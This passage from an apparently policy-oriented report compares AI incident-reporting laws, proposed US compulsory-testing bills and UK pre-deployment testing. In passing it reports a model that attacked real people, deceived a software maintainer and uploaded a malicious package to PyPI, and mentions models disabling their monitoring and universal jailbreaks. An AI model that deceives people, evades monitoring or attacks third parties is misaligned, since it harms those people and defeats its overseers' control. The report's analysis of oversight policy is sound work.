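- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
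- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same thing.

The order also influenced companies that never received one. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. CAISI's requests therefore carry a threat that the UK institute's do not. The threat is less effective against developers of open-weight models, because no order can recall downloaded copies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*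 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's vetting framework exempts open models altogether.

### Reports that developers must make anyway

Some laws require developers to report serious incidents whatever an evaluator decides. The most important are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
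| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What developers must report | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer | Much the same as in California |
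| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public-safety agency for the 24-hour notice | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
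| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may share reports with other government bodies | Broadly follows California |

The EU's deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act itself still requires the company to report incidents involving its most powerful models.

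A finding from a government test would rarely trigger any of these duties, because they mostly apply after someone has suffered harm. If the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in a chatbot on sale, or found that a model was unusually good at hacking, the developer wouldn't have to report it as an incident to the EU, California or New York.

The July 2026 incident is a closer case, but it probably falls outside all three laws too. Mythos 5 attacked real people, but the institute found no real-world harm, so the incident doesn't meet the EU's definition. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer. The California law also covers loss of control, but only if it causes death or injury. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in a way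 that showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition might well have covered the incident, but the state later amended the act to match California's more closely.

The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI in one of Anthropic's own tests comes closer to triggering a duty to report, because it ran on real systems. The EU code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, so whether it applies would depend on how serious this one was.

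California's reporting rule on deception by models exempts evaluations designed to elicit it. If a government tester checks whether a model will disable its monitoring, the developer doesn't have to report it when the model does so. The developer may have to report the same behaviour if it occurs unintentionally during a hacking test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Evaluators should therefore record the purpose of each test.

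An evaluator's private notice can also start the developer's legal deadline for reporting an incident. California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident, and New York gives it 72 hours from when it learns of the incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. A dated notice makes it hard for the developer to argue later that it didn't know. California also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, so an evaluator could file a report itself if its testing agreement allowed this.

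Two broader duties may be more useful than incident reporting. Under the EU code, a developer must update the safety report it files with the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risks are acceptable has been materially undermined. A working jailbreak from a government tester could easily undermine that case. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. A company that publicly denied a government finding it knew to be correct might break that rule, and California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

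None of these laws requires a developer to tell its competitors about a shared problem. The regulator that receives a report could warn them, but California's confidentiality rules are designed for sharing reports within government. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without company names, which would come too late to help another developer fix the problem.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

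*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ more in who does the testing, which determines who would notice that several companies' models share a dangerous behaviour.

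The FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations licensed by the regulator. Its July version defined a reportable "critical safety incident" much as California does, but *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists loss of control without requiring that anyone be hurt. The July 2026 incident might therefore have counted. Reports would go to a new under secretary for AI security.

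That version also included a confidential reporting channel for developers and the public. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that it had no protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could be fired for reporting a danger. The July bill would also have displaced the California and New York laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

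Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It too relies on independent organisations for testing. Schiff had backed placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). A monitor who sees only one company can't tell whether other companies' models share a flaw, so under either bill the regulator would have to collect and compare the monitors' findings.

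The SAFE AI Act handles this better because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and public release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the draft in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). If CAISI had staff at five developers, it could learn of a weakness at one and check the other four the same week. The commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as the maintainer in July.

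The draft's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues don't describe a rule for warning other developers in any of the three proposals. Congress should add one, because an evaluator with a legal right to enter a company could still face a lawsuit for telling a competitor what it found there.

The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September relies on outside auditors instead. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December 2026. It's unclear whether auditors will have to send dangerous findings to CAISI. An auditor normally owes its clients confidentiality, so one that found the same flaw in two clients' models might be free to tell only those clients, each separately.

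Britain has no comparable bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). He also defended the voluntary system, saying the institute was already getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. That defence has looked weaker since September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests.

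A British law might not have changed that, however, because Britain can most easily require testing as a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations only. A law would also have to define what the institute tests. Otherwise a company could comply by submitting a model on its own and then sell it as an agent with internet access and passwords, which can do much more harm. A right to test would not in itself allow the institute to send its findings to competitors or publish them over a company's objection, so ministers would need to decide whether to permit either.

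### Whether compulsion would end cooperation

If the law compelled companies to share information with evaluators, the evaluators could lose much of what they now receive, such as Anthropic's live filter scores and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. Anthropic was also in daily contact with government testers at critical times. A law could hardly list everything of this kind that a tester might need. A company that feared losing its licence might have its lawyers hand over only what the law required.

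Under a voluntary system, however, a company chooses which models to submit for testing, how early to submit them and how much help to give the testers. It can also withdraw after a result it dislikes. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason to limit testing or withdraw.

The Fable 5 case provides some evidence for each side. After the order, Anthropic offered the government more cooperation, including staff to work alongside evaluators and computing power for their research. But it was trying to get its best products back on sale, so the offer is weak evidence of how candid companies would be under a permanent law. There are also signs that companies could become less candid. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched". Companies that saw a competitor's product go offline within days because of a narrow jailbreak now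 have a reason to look less hard for jailbreaks in their own models, or to keep quiet about them.

Much of that damage came from the way the government acted. It had no published standard for a dangerous jailbreak, so companies could not prepare to meet one. It set a 90-minute deadline and sent a private letter without specific reasons. Anthropic opposed the order but supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, with the same rules for every developer.

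American airlines must report accidents, but since 1976 pilots have also been able to send NASA confidential reports of their own mistakes, which the aviation regulator generally doesn't use to punish them. AI law could work similarly. Developers would have to provide their models for testing, answer serious findings by a deadline and report incidents. Anything else they volunteered, such as live filter scores or a jailbreak their own staff had found, could not be used to penalise them unless they had ignored the danger. Some companies would still volunteer less than they do today, but none could keep a dangerous model from testers by declining to sign an agreement.
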